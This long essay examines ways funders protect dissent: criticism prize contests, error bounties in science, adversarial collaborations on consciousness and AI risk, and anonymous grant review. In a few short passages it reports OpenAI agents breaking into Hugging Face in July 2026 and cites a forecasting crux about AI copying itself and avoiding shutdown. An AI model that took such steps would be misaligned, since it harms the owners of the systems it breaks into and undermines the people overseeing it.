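The contest with the most entries had the broadest subject. *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) invited criticism of any idea, organisation or practice in effective altruism. The Future Fund's regranting programme supplied the money. Main prizes were worth $20,000, second prizes $5,000 and honourable mentions $1,000, and the organisers offered to consider paying in advance people who couldn't otherwise afford to work on a large project. They also offered a further $100,000 for work likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment". They eventually awarded the smaller prizes but not the $100,000.

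At least two judges read each entry, no judge had a veto, and judges were to recuse themselves if they had a conflict of interest. The panel included Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, a research fellow at Longview and several people from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which helped run the contest.

One reader went through the 31 winners and found only four that criticised effective altruism itself, meaning they might make a member think less of it or consider leaving. Those four received $12,000, a tenth of the money. The count depends on that narrow definition. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for disputing the assumptions behind a standard forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, written by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Nuño Sempere won $5,000 for a critical review of $200 million in Open Philanthropy grants for criminal justice reform. Both questioned premises or decisions of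 the movement's largest funder without attacking the movement itself. Thorstad received $1,000 for a paper on extinction risk, and the organisers gave another $1,000 to a reader for a good reply to it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had objected to the design in an essay written before the judging. Mowshowitz welcomed paid criticism but thought the rules steered people towards small corrections. The organisers said they wanted to reward whatever changed their minds, then listed seven other virtues. One was to be "constructive and action-relevant", which Mowshowitz thought would silence anyone who had found a serious problem but had no remedy. The suggested formats, such as checking facts or evaluating an organisation, mostly relied on the movement's basic assumptions. Mowshowitz could accept insiders as judges if they considered only whether their minds had changed, but not if they also scored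 entries for good manners in argument. The judges disagreed with many of these claims but gave the essay $1,000.

Some of the judges' comments fit Mowshowitz's complaint. One judge suspected that the more an entry challenged the movement's foundations, the fewer clear recommendations it offered. Another, who described themselves as left-leaning, thought that well-informed criticism from the left was what was most obviously missing, and liked a suggestion for a second panel of the movement's opponents.

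A judge who had read 170 entries gave a different reason why the winners might not look fundamental. The judge wrote that a really deep challenge doesn't move people when they read it but slightly changes what they notice afterwards, and that after about three years they think differently and have forgotten where the idea came from. This may well be true, though nobody can check an influence that leaves no trace. If it is, a panel that reports within weeks of the deadline will tend to miss the most important criticism, and funders would do better to award prizes several years later.

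The contest turned out to be weakest at scrutinizing its own source of money. It drew 341 entries and had a large panel of judges, but an essay arguing that reliance on rich donors gave the movement a conflict of interest won no prize. The essay's examples included FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was paying for the prizes. One judge listed it among the notable entries that had won nothing, and a commenter on the results wondered why nobody had looked into where the fortune came from. FTX collapsed within weeks. The essay did not predict fraud, and there is no evidence that the judges passed over it to protect their donor. After FTX's money had gone, a reader who had found such prizes an effective way to get useful criticism asked in *Prizes for EA red teaming* whether they would return.

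### Numbers a critic can correct

GiveWell recommends charities mainly for their cost-effectiveness, which Arjmand (2022), in *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses*, called the most important input to GiveWell's decisions. It publishes the calculations as spreadsheets, so a contest entrant could name a cell, propose another value and calculate how the result would change.

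GiveWell gave $20,000 each to two entries, $5,000 each to eight, and $500 to each of the other 39. One first-prize entry, by Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, proposed six changes to the analysis of programmes that treat drinking water with chlorine. GiveWell expected these to change its estimate for one such programme by very roughly 5 to 10%. The other first-prize entry, by Noah Haber, showed that ranking programmes by their estimated value favours those with the least certain estimates, since some will look good only by luck. GiveWell thought this might change how it handles uncertainty in general.

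A GiveWell researcher broke the 49 entries down into 100 suggestions and recorded which ones needed more work. EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest* lists follow-up work that includes a GiveWell plan for dealing with uncertainty and a response to an entry on iron fortification in India.

The largest estimated effect came from criticism that preceded the contest and helped inspire it. In July 2022, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that the long-term benefits of treating children for worms probably fade, whereas GiveWell's model held them constant. For example, a treatment that adds $10 a year to a person's income for 40 years adds $400 in total, but only $331, or 17% less, if the gain shrinks by 1% a year. GiveWell expected the criticism to lower its estimate for deworming by 10 to 30%, and calculated that the change would have influenced $2 million to $8 million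 in funding. GiveWell gave the institute $20,000.

These effects had limits. GiveWell did not expect the entries to change which charities it recommended, and it could also reject corrections. Romer and Romer Present wanted it to include another trial in its analysis of chlorination, but GiveWell refused because it found the trial's result implausible. GiveWell published its reasons, so outsiders can dispute the decision.

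AI risk funders would need a published model to get the same benefit. Around the time of the AI contest, Open Philanthropy's staff were making rough calculations to compare AI grants with biosecurity grants, and noted that the results depended heavily on the worldview assumed. Publishing such calculations would give critics something definite to change, but it would also encourage them to argue about what is easy to quantify. Someone who thinks that funding safety work at AI companies makes the companies more reckless is questioning whether the funding helps or harms, which matters far more than a 10% correction to the size of a benefit.

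GiveWell has since held another contest, for critiques of the predictions it makes about its grants. One prediction was that chlorination devices would serve at least 5.8 million people in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh by the end of a programme's fourth year. The results will eventually show whether the critics or the grantmakers were right, so neither has to rely on a panel's opinion. AI funders could also invite critiques of their predictions about what their grantees will achieve.

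### Paying people to find errors in science

Few people are paid to criticize published research. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* recounts a well-known case in which the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff left five of 20 countries out of a key calculation. The error came to light only because Thomas Herndon tried to reproduce their results. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error but stood by their overall conclusion. The psychologist Malte Elson thinks science can't depend on finding errors by chance like this.

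Elson and Ruben Arslan launched a programme called ERROR in 2024, with an initial 250,000 Swiss francs, according to George Washington University's *European academics seeking investigators* (2024). They copied the bug bounties that software companies pay to people who find security flaws. The University of Bern's *ERROR* states that more severe errors earn larger payments. Reviewers receive 250 to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, plus up to 2,500 francs for what they find. The paper's authors must agree to the check, and ERROR pays them too, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*.

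The first review found only minor errors, and the journal's editor saw no need for a correction. In January 2025 a later review, ERROR (2025), reported a major error affecting a core conclusion of a 2018 paper that linked police killings to regional racial bias. ERROR recommended that the authors seek a correction.

Elson and Arslan planned 100 reviews in four years. At the last count they had finished nine, with eight more under way. Many of the people they approached declined, or agreed and then stopped answering. The project had enough money, since nine reviewers at the top rate would have cost 31,500 francs, an eighth of the starting fund. But checking a colleague's paper closely takes a lot of work, and for many scientists a few thousand francs may not make up for the lost time and the awkwardness.

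Unnoticed mistakes in medical trials can spread widely. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes an initiative called Audit Clinical Evidence, which by its own count found 139 violations of research integrity in its first two audits. The flawed trials had been cited in 26 clinical guidelines and 94 systematic reviews.

Replication grants pay people to repeat a study, whatever the result. With money from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. By 2021 it had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, and the effects it measured were typically 85% smaller than the originals. The work took about eight years, partly because the papers described their methods too vaguely and some of the original scientists wouldn't help. No prize could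 have funded a laboratory for that long. Replication suits experiments on AI systems better than disputes over AI risk strategy, because nobody can rerun a forecast about 2043.

### The AI essays three years later

AI's very rapid progress in 2025 and 2026 affects the winning essays differently. Halperin and colleagues reasoned that if people expected to be much richer soon, or dead, they would save less and real interest rates would rise. They may have been right about what investors expected in 2023. But investors' expectations now look like much weaker evidence that transformative AI was not near.

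Cohen's essay may be correct but now apply to less of what companies build. Its argument concerned systems that only imitate people, and companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results. Wheaton's estimate is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which showed that AI systems can do serious damage their developers did not want, but it does not establish that the agents had hidden their goals during training.

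The other three essays are about how to reason about the risk, a question that faster progress does not settle. A catastrophe that requires two steps illustrates Bates's point. Suppose each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, and nobody knows which. The four equally likely combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The average is 25%, but in three of the four cases the risk is below 10%. A funder who looks only at the average may miss how important it is to find out which case is real.

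Open Philanthropy's outlook seems to have moved away from the views of most of the winners. In 2023 its judges put the chance of AGI within 20 years at between 10% and 45%. By 2026 Coefficient's AI team thought transformative AI might be only a few years away. The comparison is loose because the people and definitions differ. Events in those years also gave staff good reasons to expect AI sooner, whatever they had thought of the essays.

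Some winners developed their arguments further. Cohen wrote an updated version with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, and Halperin, Chow and Mazlish turned theirs into an academic paper. The contest did not pay for this later work. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) records a single award of $225,000, so the donor did make one payment to the people challenging its premises.

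### Why a prize rarely keeps a critic going

Contests do badly on the first of the four questions, whether a protection pays dissenters enough to keep working. Open Philanthropy's contest paid an average of $1,667 per entry, about a week's pay for someone who earns $80,000 a year, and 129 of the 135 entries received nothing. Bates did exceptionally well, winning $55,000 across three of these contests in about a year, but even that wouldn't support most researchers for long, and nobody could have planned on it. GiveWell's $500 for every serious entry is fairer to people who lose, but it covers only an evening or two of work.

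The funders used almost no outside judges. The Future Fund's superforecasters would have been the exception, but the fund collapsed before they could judge anything. Outsiders could estimate the effect on spending only for GiveWell's contest, because GiveWell had already published the model behind its grants.

Prizes do somewhat better when the result is unwelcome, because a funder can't easily take back money it has already paid for an essay it dislikes. But the winner's next application goes to the same staff as everyone else's, and a prize doesn't guarantee how they will treat it. The award to the Forecasting Research Institute is stronger evidence of tolerance than the essay prizes, because Open Philanthropy publicly rewarded a challenge from a group it was already supporting.

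Open Philanthropy and GiveWell both found some of their most valuable criticism outside their own contests. Open Philanthropy singled out the forecasting tournament, and GiveWell's largest estimated change came from a critique by the Happier Lives Institute, which also won $1,000 in the effective altruism contest. Organisations with staff produced both. A funder that wants more criticism like this could spend its next contest's budget on a few researchers' salaries, though it would then have to decide which critics to employ.

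## Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what evidence would count for each side. Psychologists developed the method, and funders have since used it to study theories of consciousness and the risk that AI will destroy humanity. Unlike prizes, it gives dissenters a say in how to frame the question.

### Kahneman's protocol

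*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports an adversarial collaboration on how people judge probabilities. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had told people about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman believed that people were judging by resemblance, since Linda sounds like a feminist. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording was responsible, because "bank tellers and feminists" can mean the two groups added together, as "friends and colleagues" often does.

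Hertwig proposed a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are feminists", and predicted that the mistake would disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Separate groups of students each estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description, sometimes alongside unrelated ones such as "high school teachers". The table gives the average estimates.

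| Unrelated descriptions | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (joint design) | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| None (Hertwig's proposal) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five (Kahneman's proposal) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment favoured Kahneman. Hertwig then proposed removing the unrelated description, and the mistake disappeared with the new phrase. Kahneman proposed adding five unrelated descriptions, and the mistake returned. Neither had foreseen that these descriptions would matter so much. They still disagreed about the reason, though each conceded a limit to his claim. Two decades later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the mistake again for Linda but not for a second character, and found no support for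 Hertwig's explanation.

Kahneman had drafted a protocol, which the three revised after their own mishaps:

1. Before writing a critique, propose joint research. If the disagreement is deep, ask a colleague whom both sides trust to be the arbiter.
2. Agree on a first study. Each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and explains in advance how it would interpret unwelcome ones. The arbiter records the answers.
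3. Repeat any unpublished experiment whose results are in dispute.
4. Expect the first study to be inconclusive, and allow each side one more.
5. Publish one article under everyone's name, with short separate discussions where disagreement remains.
6. Leave the data with the arbiter, who may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
7. Set deadlines, because delay breeds discord, and give the arbiter the deciding vote on where to publish.

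The sixth rule matters most for a dissenter facing someone more powerful, because it stops that person from burying an unwelcome result by walking away. Adversarial collaboration was older than the three had realised. The journal's *Erratum* (2001) credits Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke with settling a dispute about goal-setting in a similar way in 1988.

### Clark and Tetlock's programme

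The method remained rare. At the University of Pennsylvania, the behavioural scientist Cory Clark and the psychologist Philip Tetlock set up a project to organise more of these studies. *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* (Berger, 2022) reports that the project had ten under way by mid-2022, with several dozen researchers. Clark asks both sides to accept "conditions of falsifiability", which means naming a study that could come out either way and agreeing to modify their views at least slightly if it goes against them. Clark's slides for ASN (2022), an American society of nutrition scientists, add that the parties should agree on a definition of their disagreement, and should register their plans before collecting data.

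*Keep your enemies close*, by Clark, Tetlock and co-authors, argues that journals should make adversarial collaboration a regular part of peer review. Clark and Tetlock are less sure about disputes with high political stakes. Tetlock doubts that the method will work when the parties answer to political constituencies and demand more proof from opponents than from themselves. But *Assume a can opener*, by Clark, Isch and colleagues, argues that these debates need it most, because people can't otherwise speak freely. AI risk strategy is one such debate, with companies, campaigners and governments watching the results.

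*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports whether participants thought the effort worthwhile, based on replies from 29 of the 87 people approached, who had worked on 13 projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, but serious conflict was rare and 27 would do it again. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody thought the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their beliefs enough.

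These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied and two of the three researchers run the Pennsylvania project. One participant had found the start stressful because the person who proposed the study was "roughly 10 times more accomplished". A junior researcher who might one day need that person's support could find it hard to keep disagreeing about the design. Isch and colleagues also suspect that people with weak theories avoid such tests, and suggest recruiting a theory's less prominent supporters when the leading ones refuse.

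### Two theories of consciousness

In 2019 the Templeton World Charity Foundation was putting $20 million into contests between theories of consciousness. The foundation hoped to reduce the number of theories. Mind Matters' *Quest for Consciousness* (2019) reported that supporters of the first two theories had agreed to admit that theirs was flawed if the results went against them.

According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). The theory's supporters, led by Giulio Tononi, locate consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene helped develop, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, in a sudden burst called ignition. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this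 broadcast.

Neither theory's mathematical or computational core is easy to test, so the two camps agreed to test what each theory implied about the brain. They fixed their predictions and the criteria for failure in advance, in a plan published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). Laboratories committed to neither theory then did the experiments. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and invented characters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with scanners and, in 34 epilepsy patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

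| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | Mainly at the back, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the image appears and again when it goes | Some lasting activity at the back; a prefrontal burst at the start but not at the end |
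| Which areas work in step? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The prefrontal cortex and visual areas, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory; an exploratory one found brief links with the prefrontal cortex |

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported these results in *Nature*. The missing burst when an image disappears is hard for workspace theorists to explain away. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes fitted the predicted pattern in the planned analysis, although many responded when the image appeared. The missing synchrony at the back of the brain is weaker evidence against integrated information theory, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner, and each camp added its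 own interpretation.

### The quarrel over the results

The first results became public in June 2023. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory, had bet the philosopher David Chalmers 25 years earlier that science would by then have found how the brain produces consciousness. He conceded, and Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* links his concession to the experiments. In September more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented it as a leading theory, and argued that the experiments hadn't tested its core claims. Critics and defenders were still arguing in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025.

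Part of the letter's complaint about the experiments applies to both theories. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* judges all three predictions fairly peripheral, because deriving a pattern of brain activity from either theory takes many further assumptions. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could revise the claim about the brain and keep the theory's core.

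Workspace theorists have since done something like this. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up study in monkeys and mice that also tests for a burst when the image disappears. This time the theorists make only a "weak theoretical commitment" to the burst, on the grounds that an animal may not notice the image's disappearance. That may be a fair refinement, but the theory failed this test in people. The protocol at least records the retreat, so readers can compare it with the original prediction.

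Both camps appear to have kept their place in the research. Templeton funded the University of Birmingham's *Accelerating Research on Consciousness*, one laboratory's share of the first contest, from January 2020 to August 2024. Tononi, Koch and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache all co-wrote the 2026 protocol. A 2022 Templeton grant pays for another contest that includes integrated information theory, according to UvA-SILS's *Grant pits major theories of consciousness against each other* (2022), but Templeton awarded it before the first contest's results came out. Nobody has published a comparison of the two camps' income before and after 2023, so one of them may still have lost grants elsewhere because of the contest.

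The choice of theories mattered at least as much as the outcome. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions one count of more than 200 theories of consciousness. Templeton made two of them more prominent by paying for a contest between them, and the signatories thought one of the two didn't deserve that prominence. Templeton set up five such contests in all, as Gibbons and colleagues note, so a few other theories got the same opportunity, but most did not.

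### Eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI

In AI risk research, adversarial collaboration grew out of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The tournament's median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Participants had incentives to share persuasive arguments, yet neither group changed the other's estimates much.

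Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly taken in the case for AI risk, or that the experts rarely spoke to thoughtful sceptics. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 by having a smaller group spend eight weeks reading, debating online and talking on video calls. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results and defines an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

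| Median answer | 11 sceptics | 11 concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

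Even the small convergence owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the growing attention of governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but disagreed about how quickly the world can change and how far to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

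Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary drew opposite lessons from this. One thought that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records. Another replied, in effect, that predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than predicting that history will continue, so the sceptics had the easier job.

Open Philanthropy paid for the study and was not a neutral party, since its own view was close to that of the concerned participants. Its staff suggested some of those participants, and the institute found the rest through a wider search. The institute chose the sceptics itself, mostly superforecasters from its tournament. The sceptics prepared by reading essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, and other material that the funder's staff recommended.

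This selection left out several kinds of dissenter. No concerned participant began with an estimate above 65%, so nobody represented the view that catastrophe is nearly certain unless governments stop AI development. The central question also concerned the size of the risk, not whether to work with AI companies or try to stop them.

### What a crux is worth

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger dispute. They and the institute's staff came up with about 250 ideas, most of them resolving by 2030. For the promising ones, each participant estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, *P*(*C*), and the chance of existential catastrophe if it was, *P*(*U*|*C*). Together with the participant's overall estimate, *P*(*U*), these fix what the same person should believe after a no:

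*P*(*U*|not *C*) = (*P*(*U*) − *P*(*C*) × *P*(*U*|*C*)) / (1 − *P*(*C*))

One measure, the value of information, is how far the answer to a crux should be expected to move one person's estimate. Suppose someone puts the risk of a catastrophe at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer is yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Rosenberg and colleagues treat a question like this as roughly 5% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe happens.

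A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much the answer to a question is expected to bring two people's views closer together. On this measure, one of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the expected gap fell by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

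Large reductions in disagreement are hard to achieve because each person's present estimate is already an average over the possible answers. For example, a concerned person at 25% might give such a finding a 60% chance, and would move to 31% after a yes and 16% after a no. A sceptic at 1% gives it a 20% chance, and would move to 3% or 0.5%. The gap between them is now 24 points, and would be 28 after a yes and 15.5 after a no. If the true chance of a yes is 40%, halfway between their guesses, the expected gap is 20.5 points. If both had instead given the finding a 40% chance, and their possible estimates still averaged to 25% and 1%, the expected gap would have stayed at 24. Unless the two would swap places, a crux can be expected to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

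The groups also had different cruxes, which may be the more useful finding for a funder. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics would learn more from demonstrations of AI seeking power and from the development of lethal technologies. A funder that pays only for research on the concerned group's questions will produce evidence that few sceptics find relevant. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that a field whose members come from one network may be slow to notice a mistake.

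The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was the kind of real event that the sceptics said would count more than theory. It doesn't settle the METR question, which also concerns copying and resisting shutdown. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether their views changed as much as they had predicted.

### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasts are an easier way to test rival views, since anyone can check them later. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. That year the institute scored the tournament's near-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. Across all the questions that had come due, including those on other subjects such as climate technology,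 neither group was clearly more accurate.

The errors have since grown. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

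These scores count against people who dissented because they expected slow progress in what AI can do, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction. In the 2023 study, progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were weak cruxes, so a sceptic could have been badly wrong about mathematics and still see little reason to raise a 0.1% estimate. But the sceptics' authority in that study came largely from their record as forecasters, and on AI that record now looks worse than it did in 2023.

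Scoring lets heterodox researchers without a grant or a well-known employer publish forecasts and build a track record without a funder's approval. This helps only those whose views imply something observable within a few years.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Opponents can also work together without a funder choosing them. "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research and becoming vastly more capable than people within a few years. In "AI as Normal Technology", published the same month, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades. In November 2025, writers from both sides published a joint essay on where they agreed.

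They agreed on more than their reputations suggested. They wrote that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can, and that a system that capable would not be normal if it arrived soon. They expected AI to beat most existing benchmarks soon. They also supported more transparency from AI companies and thought governments should be able to detect a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research.

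The essay had no arbiter or experiment, and neither side promised to concede anything if events went against it. But it did make clearer where the two sides disagreed. Both had expected high benchmark scores, so the 2026 results don't settle the dispute as simply as a reader of the two original works might suppose. Better evidence would come from how quickly AI takes over whole jobs, and from whether automated research speeds up progress as much as "AI 2027" assumes.

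### Standing without a salary

Adversarial collaboration gives dissenters an equal say in a study's design and puts their names on the result, but it rarely gives them an income. The sceptics' median of 80 hours is two weeks of full-time work, which is better than the typical contest offers but not enough for a career. Templeton paid for years of research, though laboratories that backed neither theory did the experiments. Clark and Tetlock's Adversarial Collaboration Project gives an award to early-career researchers who take on such a study, which may help them enter these disputes without supporting them for long.

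An arbiter can protect the parties from each other, but the funder usually decides which dispute to fund. In the AI risk collaboration, the funder also helped decide who represented one side. Each camp could instead nominate its own representatives, with an arbiter acceptable to both. Even then, someone has to decide which camps to recognize. Pairing people who put the risk at 0.1% with people who put it at 25% makes the whole dispute look like one about probabilities, and leaves out those who object to the funder's strategy for other reasons.

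Some of those objections don't suit the method. No experiment can establish how much the distant future matters morally, although opponents could jointly examine the factual part of Thorstad's point about continuing risk. Whether safety researchers should work with AI companies is also partly a factual question. The parties could agree to study how often such researchers have changed a company's decision, but nobody can observe what the company would have done without them.

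None of these studies required a funder to change a grant. The Future Fund had promised to pay people who changed its beliefs, and Clark's conditions require participants to modify theirs, but a funder can do both without changing its budget. Coefficient could take part as an adversary by naming a programme and stating what finding would lead it to cut or expand that programme. An arbiter would then publish the finding and Coefficient's response.

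The protocol is strongest when results are unwelcome, because the parties have already agreed to publish and the arbiter holds the data. Open Philanthropy's study, for example, reported that eight weeks of argument had hardly moved the sceptics. But the protocol does not protect the sceptics' later income. Tononi and Dehaene had university posts, so they could safely defend their theories after a bad result. A dissenter who hopes for the funder's next grant has a reason to concede more than the evidence requires, unless the funder commits that grant before anyone sees the results.

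## Anonymous review and anonymous criticism

Dissenters would have less reason to soften their views if the people deciding on their next grant didn't know who they were. A funder can hide applicants' names from reviewers, or critics can hide their names from the funder. Researchers have tested hiding applicants' names in several large trials, but the evidence on anonymous criticism comes mostly from single cases.

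### Taking names off applications

In dual-anonymous review, applicants and reviewers do not know each other's identities. Most grant reviewers know who the applicants are. The NIH tested hiding applicants' identities after an analysis found that Black scientists had been 55% as likely as White scientists to win its grants between 2000 and 2006.

Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, took 1,200 applications that NIH had already judged. Black scientists had written 400 of them, 400 came from White scientists whose applications had similar original scores and other features, and 400 came from White scientists picked at random. Contractors then removed names and institutions. For each application, three new reviewers read the original and three others read the redacted version. The table gives the average scores,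 on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

| Applicants | Names visible | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

White applicants scored worse without their names, while Black applicants' scores hardly changed, so the gap between them roughly halved. The evidence that redaction affected the two groups differently is mixed, because the researchers' preregistered test on the matched groups was not statistically significant, but a second test using the random group was.

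Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. Reputation may have raised the scores of established scientists, or the applications may have suffered because applicants had expected reviewers to know who they were. A leading expert in a technique, for example, might have relied on their name instead of explaining the method. In that case, the effect would fade as applicants learned to write for anonymous review.

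Redaction often failed to hide the applicant. In 22% of the reviews of redacted applications, the reviewer correctly named the scientist or research group. Most reviewers didn't guess, but those who did were right 78% of the time. If each of three reviewers had an independent 22% chance of recognising the applicant, at least one would do so about half the time. Removing the names and checking the result took 4 to 12 hours per application.

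The Arnold and Mabel Beckman Foundation, which supports young American chemists and biologists, avoided most of that work by asking applicants to leave out their names and institutions. It introduced the rule in 2020 for the first stage of its competition, in which panels read a few hundred short proposals and invite about 100 full applications. Hultgren, Patras and Hicks (2024), in *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications*, compared the four years before the change with the years after it. The 25 most prestigious universities had submitted only about a third of the proposals but won 75% of the awards. After the change, their share of the awards fell to 45%.

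The shift lasted through the later stages, when reviewers saw names and letters of recommendation and the foundation interviewed finalists. But the evidence for it comes from 38 awards before the change and 32 after. The reviewers differed from year to year, and the foundation told them it was looking for prestige bias. The foundation also stopped showing them applicants' CVs and other funding at the first stage, and gave applicants an extra page to describe their research. The results don't show how much of the shift came from hiding names and how much from these other changes.

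Astronomers compete for time on the Hubble Space Telescope much as they compete for grants. The institute that allocates the time removed applicants' identities in steps. It took the lead scientist's name off the front page, then reduced first names to initials, listed the team alphabetically, and in 2018 removed all names. Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, analysed 15,545 applications from 16 rounds. Men's success rate had been about five percentage points higher than women's, and the gap narrowed to about two points once the changes began.

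Only the last of those rounds was fully anonymous, so the comparison is weak evidence about full anonymity. *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction* (Berkowitz, 2021) reports on the first three fully anonymous rounds. People who had never led a successful proposal led 30% of the winning ones, up from around 5% in the previous decade. Reviewers now judge the science first and only later open a separate document about the team's expertise, which can still lower a proposal's rank. An observer steps in if the discussion turns to who the applicants are. There was no comparison group, and the new rules may have encouraged more newcomers to apply.

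The Hubble result is the most encouraging for heterodox research, because newcomers often bring in ideas from elsewhere, as they did in the subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied. But a first-time applicant can have a conventional idea, and nobody measured how unusual the winning proposals were.

### What reviewers lose without a name

Grantmakers may worry that hiding names deprives reviewers of useful information about the quality of the work. *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida 2025) tested this at a neuroscience conference. Each of 657 submissions went to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who did not. Hiding the names shrank the gap in scores between students and more senior researchers by over 60%, and the gap between higher- and lower-ranked institutions by around 30%. Five years later, the papers that the anonymous process would have accepted were about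 as well cited as those the ordinary process would have accepted. The names had therefore added little useful information, if citations are a fair measure of quality. They may not be for heterodox work, which a field can ignore for years.

Tim Pleskac and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 530 submissions to a conference on judgement and decision making, with more mixed results. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (2025), they report that reviewers who saw names favoured senior co-authors and rated Asian first authors lower than White ones. But those reviewers also favoured first authors who were PhD students, whereas the neuroscience reviewers had given students lower scores. Blinded and unblinded reviews predicted eventual publication about equally well.

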